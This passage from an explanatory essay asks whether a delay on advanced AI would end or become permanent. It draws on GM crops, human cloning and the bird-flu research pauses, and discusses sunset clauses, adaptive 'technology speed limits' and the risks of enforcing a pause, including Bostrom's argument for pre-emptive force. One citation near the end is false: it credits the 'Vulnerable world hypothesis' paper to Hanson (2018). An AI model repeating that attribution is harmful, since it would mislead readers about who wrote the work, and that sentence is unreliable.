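Since a permanent halt is so much worse than a delay, people who support a delay need a reason to think it will end. *The worsening divergence of biotechnology* argues that once a society has labelled a technology too risky, the label is hard to remove, even if later evidence shows the technology is safe. Its example is genetically modified crops in the European Union, where the public and regulators remain reluctant to accept them after decades of research.

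Bird-flu research has a more encouraging history, because both pauses in it ended. In January 2012 the scientists behind the controversial experiments joined colleagues in a voluntary pause, which was planned for sixty days but lasted about a year. In October 2014 the United States government stopped funding such work on influenza and two other viruses, and it resumed funding in December 2017 under a new system of review.

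When few people want a technology, a delay is easy to enforce but can be hard to end, because few people will complain if it continues. Most countries banned the cloning of human beings after the birth of Dolly the sheep, for example, and hardly anyone has pressed them to reconsider. A delay on advanced AI would probably have the opposite problem and end too early, because so many companies and governments want the technology.

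Governments can make a delay less likely to become permanent by having it lapse on a set date unless they vote to extend it. They can also say in advance what evidence would end it sooner. *Technology Speed Limits* favours adaptive limits, which change as people learn about a technology and find ways to make it safer. In the paper's model, only an adaptive limit is both robust to uncertainty and "time-consistent", meaning the authorities would have no reason to abandon it later. Real officials may have other motives, such as avoiding blame for an accident.

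McAleese's test for whether to wait another year also shows when to end a delay. If safety research brings diminishing returns, another year of it will eventually reduce the risk from AI by less than other new technologies add to total risk in that year. He therefore thinks a delay of hundreds or thousands of years would probably be unwise, though one more year now might still help even if nobody could slow the other technologies.

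Enforcing a delay can itself be dangerous. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom imagines machines that can build a wide range of objects atom by atom, which someone could use to make self-replicating robots able to destroy the biosphere. He argues that if a country refused to accept limits on these machines and persuasion failed, other states should compel it, by a pre-emptive attack if necessary. If enforcing a delay could start a war, that risk must be weighed against the benefits of delay. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, warns against relying too heavily on governance to contain technology.

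The technology largely determines how oppressive enforcement has to be. Inspectors can monitor a few enrichment plants or data centres without watching ordinary citizens. If people could make a deadly virus in a kitchen, a reliable ban would require monitoring kitchens. It is better to delay the research that would make this so easy while only a few laboratories can do that research, and to improve vaccines and air filters in the meantime.
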